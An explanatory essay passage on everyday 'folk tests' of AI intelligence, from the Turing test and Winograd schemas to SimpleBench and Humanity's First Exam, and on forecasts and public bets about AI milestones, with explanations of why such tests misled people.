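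But when Li and colleagues tried three prompts on each of four models, only one of the twelve combinations clearly made a model better at telling when a hidden requirement applied. One prompt made GPT-5.4 more likely to assume a requirement that wasn't there. A prompt that gets a model to answer the car-wash question correctly may only make it say "drive" more often, so the test needs a control question, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card.

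The format of the input can also hide information that a person would see. A participant in the earlier LessWrong thread counted 819 numbers up to 1,000 that have their own token in GPT-2's vocabulary. A model using that vocabulary would usually receive "417" as one symbol rather than three digits, which makes multiplication harder to learn. A failure caused by this format is weak evidence about whether the model could reason about the same problem in another format.

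A model's later success on a famous question proves little, as with Ullman's popcorn story, because the answer may have entered the training data. Alexander's five prompts had been public for three years when GPT-4o drew them, and Li and colleagues warn that discussion of the car wash question may have raised the scores of the models they tested.

### New questions, same kind of mistake

A sceptic can still point out that new failures keep turning up. The models of the time failed on puns and false-belief stories that researchers altered in 2023 and 2025, and most models failed the car wash question in 2026. Developers may fix each example without fixing the underlying weakness.

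*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives this argument some support. Wu and colleagues wrote 1,145 requests that sound like ordinary planning problems, full of numbers, but can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, noticed the problem and declined to make a plan in 54.8% of cases. The requests were chosen because a strong model had already failed them, so the result doesn't show how often such mistakes happen in everyday use. Models that had gone along with an impossible request often knew the underlying fact when asked about it on its own. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to apply it, though someone relying on a model's advice is hardly better off for that.

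The best evidence on reliability comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026. It has 544 questions that most people can answer, in 136 groups of four similar questions. For example, a model has to count the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming, or follow a simple rule for rearranging symbols. To pass a group, it has to get all four questions right on every attempt.

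The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and in every group they could get the answers right at least some of the time. Under the strict rule, though, they passed an average of 85.8% of the groups. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*), which means it made at least one mistake in about one group in thirteen. The questions are harder than a random sample of easy ones because each group started from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

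Sceptics are right that the best models still make elementary mistakes, and this matters for any job in which a program works for hours without supervision. But these mistakes are much weaker evidence that the models lack common sense, because 73% of the wrong answers came from mistakes in seeing, such as misjudging where an object is or miscounting objects. Extra time to reason also helped much less with pictures than with text. Reliability varies widely between models, and the weakest of the twelve that Kelly and colleagues compared most closely passed only 18.6% of the groups.

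SimpleBench, a benchmark of trick questions in text, allows a direct comparison between models and people. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the benchmark has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, each with six options. A model's score is its average over five runs. Random guessing would score about 17%.

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 17.8% |
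| o1-preview (September 2024) | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 81.9% |
| Nine people | 83.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro (September 2026) | 86.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 86.6% |

The scores up to Gemini 3 Pro come from SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, whose title is out of date given the later results. The same page later listed Claude Fable 5 just below the human average, and Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) records the two September scores above it. Each of the nine people answered 25 questions, so their average could easily be off by five points. The best models are therefore about level with people on these questions, two years after GPT-4o did hardly better than guessing.

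Google DeepMind expects its own exam to stop being useful in the same way. It keeps 432 of the 544 questions private to keep them out of training data. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the company is also running a public contest until 15 December, with $50,000 worth of merchandise for people who find everyday questions that the best models still get wrong.

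## Forecasts and bets that used these tests

Both sides of a bet have to write down what would count as success, and by when. The forecasts described so far were about single tasks and missed in both directions. Turing's date for fooling three interrogators in ten was too early, Alexander's image generators took years instead of months, and the panel's Winograd forecast came true with less than a year to spare. Others bet on longer lists of tasks, or treated a single test as a sign of general intelligence.

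### Two hours with each candidate

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Turing had left most of the details open, so the two men agreed on their own, set out in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002):

1. A committee with one member from each side and one neutral member picks three judges and three human "foils". The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation.
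2. Each judge interviews the machine and the three foils by text message for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews. All four candidates may invent their life stories.
3. Each judge decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine. The machine has to fool at least two of the three judges.
4. Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human. The machine's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two foils.

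The machine has to meet both conditions. Even if the judges could find no difference between the machine and the foils, it would still fail the ranking part fairly often, because they would in effect be ranking the four at random. Each session has at least three trials, but the rules don't state how many the machine must pass.

Kurzweil has been careful about claiming victory. When the University of Reading announced in 2014 that Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, he posted a transcript and judged the chatbot inadequate. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims.

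More claims followed Jones and Bergen's experiment, including Rao's June 2026 article, *AI has passed the Turing test*. Jones and Bergen's result doesn't settle Kurzweil and Kapor's bet. Their games were far shorter than the two hours that the bet's judges will have with each candidate, and the committee can choose judges who know how language models fail. But ChatGPT 5.2 held up well in the much longer Finnish games. In mid-2025, the Manifold prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave Kurzweil a 60% chance, which now looks low.

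Anyone who wants a session before the final one in 2029 has to pay for it. The bet may therefore end years after a machine could first have won it, because the date depends on when somebody organises 24 hours of interviews.

### An exam, a pronoun and a video game

In January 2020 a Metaculus user asked when the first "weakly general" AI system would be announced. The original wording, copied in *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), sets four tasks that a typical college-educated person should find easy.

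| Task | Closest known result |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize | GPT-4.5 in 2025, in five-minute games |
| Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande | A fine-tuned model, 91% by 2021 |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in March 2023 (600 was enough in 2016), but not under these conditions |
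| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | No clear case |

One system has to do all four and be unified enough to explain its answer to an exam question or report on its progress in the game. A credible statement from the developers is enough, without a demonstration. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two experts of his choosing will vote.

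The forecasters' median date was 2050 in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. It fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, but had risen to October 2042 by early 2022. By spring 2023 it was January 2026. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) recorded a median of May 2027 in July 2025. Three months later, the median was October 2027.

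The largest fall began in April 2022, when Google announced PaLM. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* quotes forecasters explaining why they changed their minds. They wrote that the results confirmed the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, and that Google could now improve performance by using more computing power. None of them mentions PaLM's explanations of jokes. In May DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images and play Atari games. One forecaster moved his prediction from 2034 to 2026 on that news, because his main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to combine language and games in one system.

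Alexander was unimpressed by the forecasters' record. They had moved the date 20 years earlier after GPT-3, moved it about 15 years later "for approximately no reason", and then moved it earlier than ever in response to papers that mostly confirmed what people already suspected. When he wrote in 2023, the early forecasts seemed to have been far too late. The 2023 forecast may have been too early, since the median had moved well past January 2026 as that date approached.

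The later dates are more likely due to the detailed resolution criteria than to disappointment with AI in general, since models improved enormously between spring 2023 and October 2025. One bettor on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. Criteria like these are met only when the slowest task is done. If each of four tasks independently has an 80% chance of being done by some date, the chance that all four are done by then is only 41%. The slowest task may also be delayed because no company has a reason to spend money on an Atari game from 1984.

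This matters because forecasters used the question to time later advances. In October 2025 they expected superintelligent AI about 33 months after the first weakly general system, according to the question page by Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Anyone who started counting only after a system had passed the four tasks could start years late.

### Films, novels and kitchens

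In 2022 Elon Musk said that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Gary Marcus replied with five things he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029, and offered to bet that it would manage fewer than three of them. The stake soon grew to $500,000, but Musk didn't take the bet. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, argued that Musk had misled the public about how far AI still had to go.

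Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a different bet with Marcus in December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, four of them from the original five. Marcus and Brundage left out the kitchen task and everything else that needs a robot. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027. The verdicts in the table are estimates for late 2026, since no judges have ruled on either list.

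| Task | List | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists, the characters' motives and when to laugh | Both | Probably |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Both | Yes, or very nearly |
| Cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen | 2022 | No |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Both | Arguable |
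| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Both | Probably |
| Write engaging obituaries without inventing facts | 2024 | Probably |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | 2024 | Probably |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | 2024 | Arguable |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | 2024 | No clear case |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | 2024 | No clear case |
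| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | 2024 | Arguable |

By this count Marcus would already have lost the 2022 bet, three years early, on the film, the novel and the proofs. He could still object that models have not been shown to do the film task "reliably", because the best ones make most of their elementary mistakes when they look at pictures. The case for the proofs is stronger, since Claude Fable 5.2 has formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Code is harder to score because AI agents write programs far longer than 10,000 lines, but the programs have bugs, as do nearly all programs of that length written by people.

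By January 2025, forecasters expected this. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* lists a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of the five before 2030, with 99% for the novel and 90% for the proofs. But Musk could have won the money without being right about AGI. Models that can discuss a novel and formalise a proof still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on office tasks.

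Musk's next forecast, made in 2024, did worse. He guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against this too, and writes in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that an investor proposed raising the stake to $10 million. Two months after the deadline, most of the models Opper tested failed the car wash question.

The terms of the Brundage bet are better than those of most folk tests. The judges can count a task as feasible even if nobody has attempted it, as long as it would take no more than about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. This avoids the problem with *Montezuma's Revenge*. When the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, Marcus and Brundage narrowed it to 20 papers, from different areas, that rely only on mathematics already in formal libraries. The AI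 has to get all 20 right.

Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so at face value he needed to be at least 91% sure of winning (20 ÷ 22). But both will donate their stakes whatever happens, and the result decides only who picks the charity, so the 10 to 1 odds are mostly a public statement of Brundage's confidence. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave him a 17% chance of winning.

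If the judges reject AI's books and screenplays, Brundage needs all eight of the other tasks. He has a case for the discovery task, which many people would have thought hopeless in 2024, because AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The judges would have to count mathematics as science and decide that people contributed little enough.

Marcus and Brundage agree that eight out of ten would be strong evidence of general intelligence. A lower score would be much weaker evidence against it. They say ordinary adults can do four of the tasks, two need an expert, and four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. A machine that only matched ordinary adults and typical experts would score six, and Brundage would lose the bet.

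### Essays, hit songs and Angry Birds

Surveys of AI researchers cover more tasks than any bet. In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports answers from 352 of them, though only a few dozen were asked about each milestone.

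The researchers expected AI to become the best player of the video game Angry Birds in about three years, and to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant in under six. They expected AI to need 9.6 years, until 2026, to write a high-school history essay that would earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors, 11.4 years to write a song good enough for the US Top 40, and 33 years to write a *New York Times* bestseller.

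ChatGPT could write the essay by the end of 2022, more than three years ahead of the forecast. AI had still not mastered Angry Birds or laundry folding in 2023, when Alexander reviewed the list. Robots have folded laundry since, but apparently not as fast as a shop assistant. Writing came first this time, and the researchers had the order wrong, as Simon and Hofstadter had with chess and poetry.

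Alexander gives a more flattering account of the essay forecast, in which the 2016 researchers had said 2023, "exactly right". The difference comes from the wording of the survey's questions. Some researchers gave the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of happening, while others gave its chance of happening within 10, 25 or 50 years. The second wording produces later dates. Grace and her colleagues averaged the two, and Alexander seems to have used only the first. Because the forecast changes by three years with the wording, a match to the exact year doesn't mean much.

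The researchers did much worse when Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022. ChatGPT came out a few months later, and Alexander's three judges decided it met five of the milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. The researchers also expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although the program Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019. The milestones they expected soonest were hardly more likely than the others to come first, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2.

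Alexander suspects that many researchers were expressing how hard a problem seemed rather than estimating a date. Someone who thinks a problem is hard but not hopeless may say "six years" in both 2016 and 2022. Between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, half the shift expected if researchers had simply repeated the same number of years. This would explain why the first survey looked good on some milestones and the second looked bad, even if the researchers' knowledge hadn't changed.

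The creative milestones are the hardest to score. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that by 2019 researchers had moved their forecast for an AI-written bestseller forward to 2034. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to produce a song by 2028 that listeners couldn't tell from a new one by Taylor Swift. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI-generated act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country downloads, but that takes only a few thousand sales and is far short of reaching the Top 40.

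Even a real hit might not settle whether AI can do the task, because a person could have written the words or picked the best of a thousand attempts. The lack of a hit doesn't settle it either, because in the 2023 survey, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year "if they chose to", and no leading lab has much reason to try for the bestseller list.

### Gold medals as a control

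The record so far doesn't show that folk tests were the problem. People may be bad at forecasting any AI milestone. Forecasts of formal achievements, such as passing a mathematics exam, offer a check because these achievements have clear rules and don't test warmth or humour.

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, some of them experts on the risks in question and others "superforecasters", who had an unusually good record on short-range questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what happened. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%.

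They also underrated progress on three benchmarks. The percentages are the probabilities that each group gave to the results AI actually achieved.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |

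QuALITY is the closest of the four to a folk test, since it resembles Marcus's questions about novels, and its result surprised both groups the least. Four questions are too few to prove that formal achievements are harder to predict, but these four don't suggest that such achievements are easier to predict.

In a 2016 survey, researchers expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, in about 34 years. In late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human scored 90. In a 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem in 27 years. These are seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a million-dollar reward.

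| Forecast | Criterion | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil and Kapor, 2002 | Two-hour Turing test | Kurzweil: by the end of 2029; Kapor: not by then | Not yet decided |
| Metaculus, 2020 | Four tasks by one system | 2050, later 2026, then 2027 | Three tasks roughly met by 2025; no clear case for the game |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Best at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by 2023 |
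| Same survey | Fold laundry like a shop assistant | About 2022 | Not by 2023 |
| Same survey | High-school history essay | 2026 | 2022 |
| Same survey | Top 40 song | 2027 | No clear case |
| Same survey | Bestselling book | 2049 | No clear case |
| Same survey | Match the best in the Putnam | 2050 | 2025 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Millennium-type problem, without human help | 2050 | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI in 2026 |
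| Marcus, 2022 | Three of five tasks | Not by 2029 | Probably met by 2026 |
| Tournament, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% to 8.6% | July 2025 |
| Marcus and Brundage, 2024 | Eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Metaculus: 17% | Five probable, three arguable |

The biggest errors in the table are about mathematics. Researchers' forecasts were off by more than three years for the essay and about 25 years for the Putnam. The comparison is a little unfair, because a forecast of 2050 leaves room for a much larger error than a forecast of 2026 when the event happens early. Still, researchers misjudged by decades the kind of problem they understood best, so everyday ideas about minds can't explain all of their mistakes.

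The tournament's forecasters guessed too low on AI because of something specific to AI, since they were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was 0.01 million.

AI has kept improving at mathematics faster than people expect. *Hurtling through 2026* predicted that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, after every model had failed the hardest one in 2025. Several systems then got perfect scores. A second prediction, that AI would write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch, was harder to score. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs that a computer could check, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the work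 well enough to write the paper alone.

Folk tests produce this kind of dispute all the time, which sets the two groups apart. Forecasters were badly wrong about the Olympiad gold, but they could find out that they were wrong, and when. People are still arguing over whether a machine has passed the Turing test, while Marcus and Brundage have given their judges months to decide whether AI can follow a film.

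Forecasts over a single year have gone better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey in which the median forecasts of 2025 scores on five benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. Half of these forecasters expected AI to outperform people at essentially everything by 2030, so they were unlikely to guess too low. They also had a recent score on each benchmark to start from, but no such score existed for a hit song or a competent cook.

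## Why the tests misled people

When a machine passed a folk test, it usually lacked the wider abilities people had assumed it would need to pass. Folk tests don't explain all the poor forecasts, though, because experts have also been badly wrong about AI and mathematics.

| Test | What people thought it required | How a machine did it | What else that machine could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the world chess champion, 1997 | General intelligence | Very fast search on chips built for chess | Nothing |
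| Make children laugh, 1997 | A sense of humour | Dictionary words fitted into a few riddle patterns | Nothing |
| Write verse that readers take for a person's, by 2017 | Feelings, or at least an understanding of poetry | A small neural network | Nothing |
| Resolve 90% of Winograd schemas, 2019 | Common sense | A pre-trained language model with extra practice on pronouns | Other short language exercises |
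| Explain new jokes, 2022 | Wide knowledge of people and physical things, perhaps a body | A large language model that had seen two examples | Many language tasks, but arithmetic only at a child's level |
| Match six-year-olds on false-belief stories, 2023 | A theory of mind | A general language model | Write code, pass a simulated bar exam |
| Pass a five-minute Turing test, 2025 | The ability to think | A general language model playing a shy young person | Essays, code and translation, as older models could |
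| Draw a raven with a key in its mouth, 2025 | General intelligence, according to one bettor | A general model that also produces images | Conversation, code and much else, but not more crowded pictures |

People have explained this gap in several ways, and none of the explanations covers every case.

### Hard for people, easy for machines

People tend to judge how hard a task is by how few people can do it. Hardly anyone can play chess like a grandmaster, but almost everyone can hold a conversation, so chess looks harder. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that the reverse is true for machines. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around was difficult or impossible. This is now called Moravec's paradox.

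He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made their brains extremely good at both. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, so we do it badly and it feels difficult. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) applies this to chess, arguing that people are bad at the game and that playing it far better than any person isn't computationally hard.

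We also don't notice most of what our brains do, so early researchers tried to program only the part they could observe in themselves. In Hanson and Moravec's (1998) debate, Moravec called it a "giant mistake" to expect full intelligence from "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought".

Moravec's paradox fits chess, since Deep Blue could beat Kasparov without being able to pick up a chess piece, but it doesn't fit conversation. In 1998 Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that was slowly flooding as computers improved. He put arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and social interaction on the highest peaks, next to walking and hand-eye coordination. Language models can now pass for people in conversation, yet no robot can cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, so the abilities he put on the peaks were not equally hard for machines.

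Moravec's ranking has persisted even though the evidence no longer supports it. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) lists socialising and recognising emotions among the things that are hard for computers. Children interviewed for *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (2025) also expected AI to struggle with feelings, and one said that it "doesn't know about relationships".

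The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has ever tested the paradox. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, because they find them boring. They also mostly ignore tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices, because they make no progress on them. Suppose there are 100 tasks: 25 easy for both, 25 hard for both, 25 easy only for people and 25 easy only for machines. A task's difficulty for people then doesn't predict its difficulty for machines. But if researchers leave out the first 50, every remaining task is hard for one and easy for the other, and the paradox seems to hold without exception.

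Narayanan's best counterexample is recognising objects in pictures, which people used to cite as proof of the paradox. Neural networks suddenly became good at it around 2012. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind those networks before Moravec published his book, but had not thought of running the networks on graphics chips. Moravec was describing what the methods of 1988 could do, which was weak evidence of how hard it is to make a machine see.

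Even among language tasks, how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. Shortly before GPT-4 came out, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *gpt-4 prediction* that a GPT-3 model had to be larger to do fairly simple arithmetic than to translate skilfully between many languages. Most people would expect the opposite, especially if they think of computers as calculators. GPT-3 has about 175 billion weights and does at least one multiplication with each of them for every piece of a word it writes. But it could not use these multiplications to answer a question about sums, so it had to learn arithmetic from text, just as it learned French.

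Different tasks are hard for different kinds of program. Tasks without exact rules were hard for a program like Deep Blue, while GPT-3 did badly at tasks where text gave little help or one slip ruined the answer. People who had learned computers' weaknesses from chess programs were therefore poorly prepared for language models.

### Skills that come apart

Melanie Mitchell calls AI's intelligence jagged because one skill predicts similar skills in people but not in AI systems. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a definition. It starts from the reason exams work for people, which is that someone who misunderstands a concept usually does so in one of a few predictable ways. A student who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few well-chosen questions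 will reveal it.

They call such a set of questions a keystone. An interpretation *f* of a concept is a rule that labels each possible example or statement as right or wrong, and *f*\* is the correct one. If *H* is the set of interpretations that people actually hold, then *S* is a keystone if it is a smallest set of questions for which

$$f \in H \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

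Suppose no person can answer every question on an exam correctly and still have the concept wrong. A model has Potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great, if it answers every question on the exam correctly but gets the concept wrong elsewhere. If a model can do this, the exam is not a valid test of the model, however well it works for people.

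Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly. The models were wrong about 28% of the time when judging whether something was an example of the concept, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. (The paper doubles this figure to 0.55, so that guessing scores 1.) The models also failed 40% of the time when writing an example and 40% when editing one. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

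Mancoridis and colleagues also had models answer questions and then mark their own answers. The models contradicted themselves about 31% of the time, which the researchers treat as a minimum for how often the models misunderstand. That seems too strict, because a person who makes a slip and catches it on rereading would count as not understanding the subject.

The paper has other weaknesses. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers didn't give the tasks to any people. Without a human score, we can't tell how unusual the 28% and 40% are. Some of the literary concepts also depend on rhyme or syllables, and a model that receives text as numbered fragments has no direct access to their sound. But the post, which is otherwise scathing, doubts that people would do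 as badly as the models, and it is probably right.

The gap between knowing and applying has narrowed in stronger models. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested nine model configurations on scientific problems and on altered versions designed to trap models that applied the usual method automatically. On problems they could solve in the original form, the weakest configuration fell for 36% of the traps and the strongest for 3%. Extra reasoning helped every model but didn't remove the gap. In the clearest case where the usual formula stops applying, seven of the nine configurations gave exactly the wrong numbers the researchers had predicted. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports a similar improvement on stories like Ullman's, where reasoning models got the answer completely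 wrong in only two of the variations.

The best models now match people on SimpleBench's everyday trick questions, which counts against the theory in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025). The paper attributes models' strange failures to the order in which they learn. Infants have a basic grasp of objects and other people before they learn anything complicated, while language models pick up complicated abilities from text without that foundation. The paper suggests that making models larger may never supply it. The theory may be right about how the failures arose, but given the SimpleBench results, the missing foundation can't be as hard to supply as the paper suggests.

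PaLM could explain a pun about computer chips but did arithmetic only at the level of a ten-year-old, which shows that a model can be good at one skill and poor at another. In HumorBench, by contrast, training in mathematics and science also made models better at explaining cartoons. These results are compatible because a model that is better than its rivals at one task is usually better at most others, which is why Epoch AI can summarise dozens of benchmarks in one number, but a model that matches people on one task may be far above or below them on the next. Folk tests always have this problem because they compare machines with people.

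### The easiest impressive feat comes first

Yudkowsky describes a selection effect. People are unsure how hard a task is for a machine and how easy it is to find a shortcut, so they overestimate the difficulty of some tasks and underestimate that of others. The first impressive task a machine manages will therefore tend to be one whose difficulty they had greatly overestimated.

Suppose five tasks need capabilities of 40, 70, 100, 130 and 160 on some scale, but they look equally hard and everyone thinks each needs 100. Although the estimates are right on average, when a machine reaches 40 and does the easiest task, people will conclude that it has reached 100. By the time a machine can do three of the tasks, it really has reached 100. Estimates of capability based on an early success therefore need to be lowered more than those based on a later one.

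The argument also applies to the two remaining tasks, folding laundry and playing the video game Angry Birds. Both seemed easier than writing an essay but are harder than they look, which may be why researchers were too optimistic about them.

Deep Blue fits the argument well, because it mainly showed that a program could win at chess by methods that were no use elsewhere. The argument doesn't fit AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players between 2015 and 2017. Go has far more possible positions than chess, and people had often named it as the next test of intelligence. AlphaGo had learned from records of games and from playing against itself, and Yudkowsky concluded from this design that existing techniques were more general than he had thought. The early win alone might have meant only that Go was easier than it looked. DeepMind soon used a later version of the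 method to master chess and the Japanese game shogi.

Without that kind of check, a sceptic can dismiss any success by saying afterwards that the task must have been easy. How much to discount a success depends on how the machine did the task.

### Minds read into the machine

ELIZA's users confided in a program that they knew was simple, and people have much stronger reasons to confide in modern chatbots. Mitchell notes in The Yale Review that chatbots write fluently and call themselves "I". She also blames the field's name. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell preferred "complex information processing", which would have led few people to ask whether a program had a sense of humour, but John McCarthy's "artificial intelligence" won.

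*Playing With AI* (2026), a study of language models playing the text adventure *Zork*, repeats Mitchell's warning about "wishful mnemonics", words for mental abilities, such as "understands", that lead people to overrate a system. Drew McDermott coined the phrase in 1976. He suggested that a programmer who had named part of a program UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and see whether anyone still thought it understood.

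The names of tests can mislead in the same way. A model that passes a "theory of mind" test sounds as if it has a theory of mind. Sahin and colleagues found that two models passed by using a general mechanism for detecting out-of-date records. A pass would have caused much less excitement if psychologists had named the test after out-of-date records.

People can see a mind in a machine even when it doesn't use language. During his matches with Deep Blue, Kasparov said that he sensed an "alien intelligence", and at times he suspected that people were secretly helping the computer. But this tendency can't explain why the Winograd schemas misled people. Levesque wanted a test that a program couldn't pass by chatting cleverly, and RoBERTa only chose between two nouns. The test misled its makers because they were wrong about what that choice required.

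Knowing how a machine works can lead its builders to underrate it, even if users who see only the conversation overrate it. Moravec predicted in 1998 that engineers would be the last to admit that robots had minds, because they would see only mechanical parts. He added that a brain doesn't look intelligent under a microscope either.

### Pass marks and moving standards

A pass-or-fail test can hide years of progress. Karpathy listed ten inferences that a viewer needs to get the joke in the Obama photograph. Suppose a machine needs all ten and has the same independent chance of making each one. If that chance is 50%, the machine gets the joke 0.1% of the time. At 80% it still succeeds only 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Someone who tested machines on the photograph once a year would see repeated failures and then an apparently sudden success.

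Some sudden changes have causes other than this kind of scoring. Nostalgebraist describes results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. As models grew, some scores rose smoothly, some stayed at zero and then jumped, and others didn't change. Small changes in the wording of a question could also determine whether a model seemed to have an ability. A single failure therefore gives little idea of how close a model is to success.

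Progress in computer chess was easy to follow. The best programs' ratings rose from about 800 in 1956 to more than 2700 in 1997. People still misjudged what a win would mean, so hidden progress can't explain their mistakes.

After a machine passes a test, people often decide that the task never needed intelligence, a pattern known as the AI effect. It is as old as computers, which people called "giant brains" in the 1940s and 1950s because they could do arithmetic. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) remarks that GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test "barely made the news". In Hofstadter's account, people redefine real intelligence so that they have it and machines don't.

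Money can now depend on where that boundary is. Microsoft's rights under its 2019 partnership with OpenAI depended partly on when OpenAI reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an expert panel would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The panel will face the same problem as the judges of a folk test, unless somebody writes down the criteria first. Kurzweil and Kapor wrote down the criteria for their bet in 2002, so neither can change the standard now.

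### What the tests got right

Changing a standard is sometimes fair. After Deep Blue won, people should have stopped using chess as a test, because a machine without general intelligence had turned out to be much more likely to win than they had thought.

People who keep replacing tests as machines pass them are more honest if they admit that they had expected the machines to fail. Hofstadter said openly that he had been wrong about chess, and the makers of the Winograd schemas published a paper on the defeat of their own test. Anyone who wrongly expected a machine to fail should also be less confident about the next test, because their sense of what machines can't do has proved unreliable.

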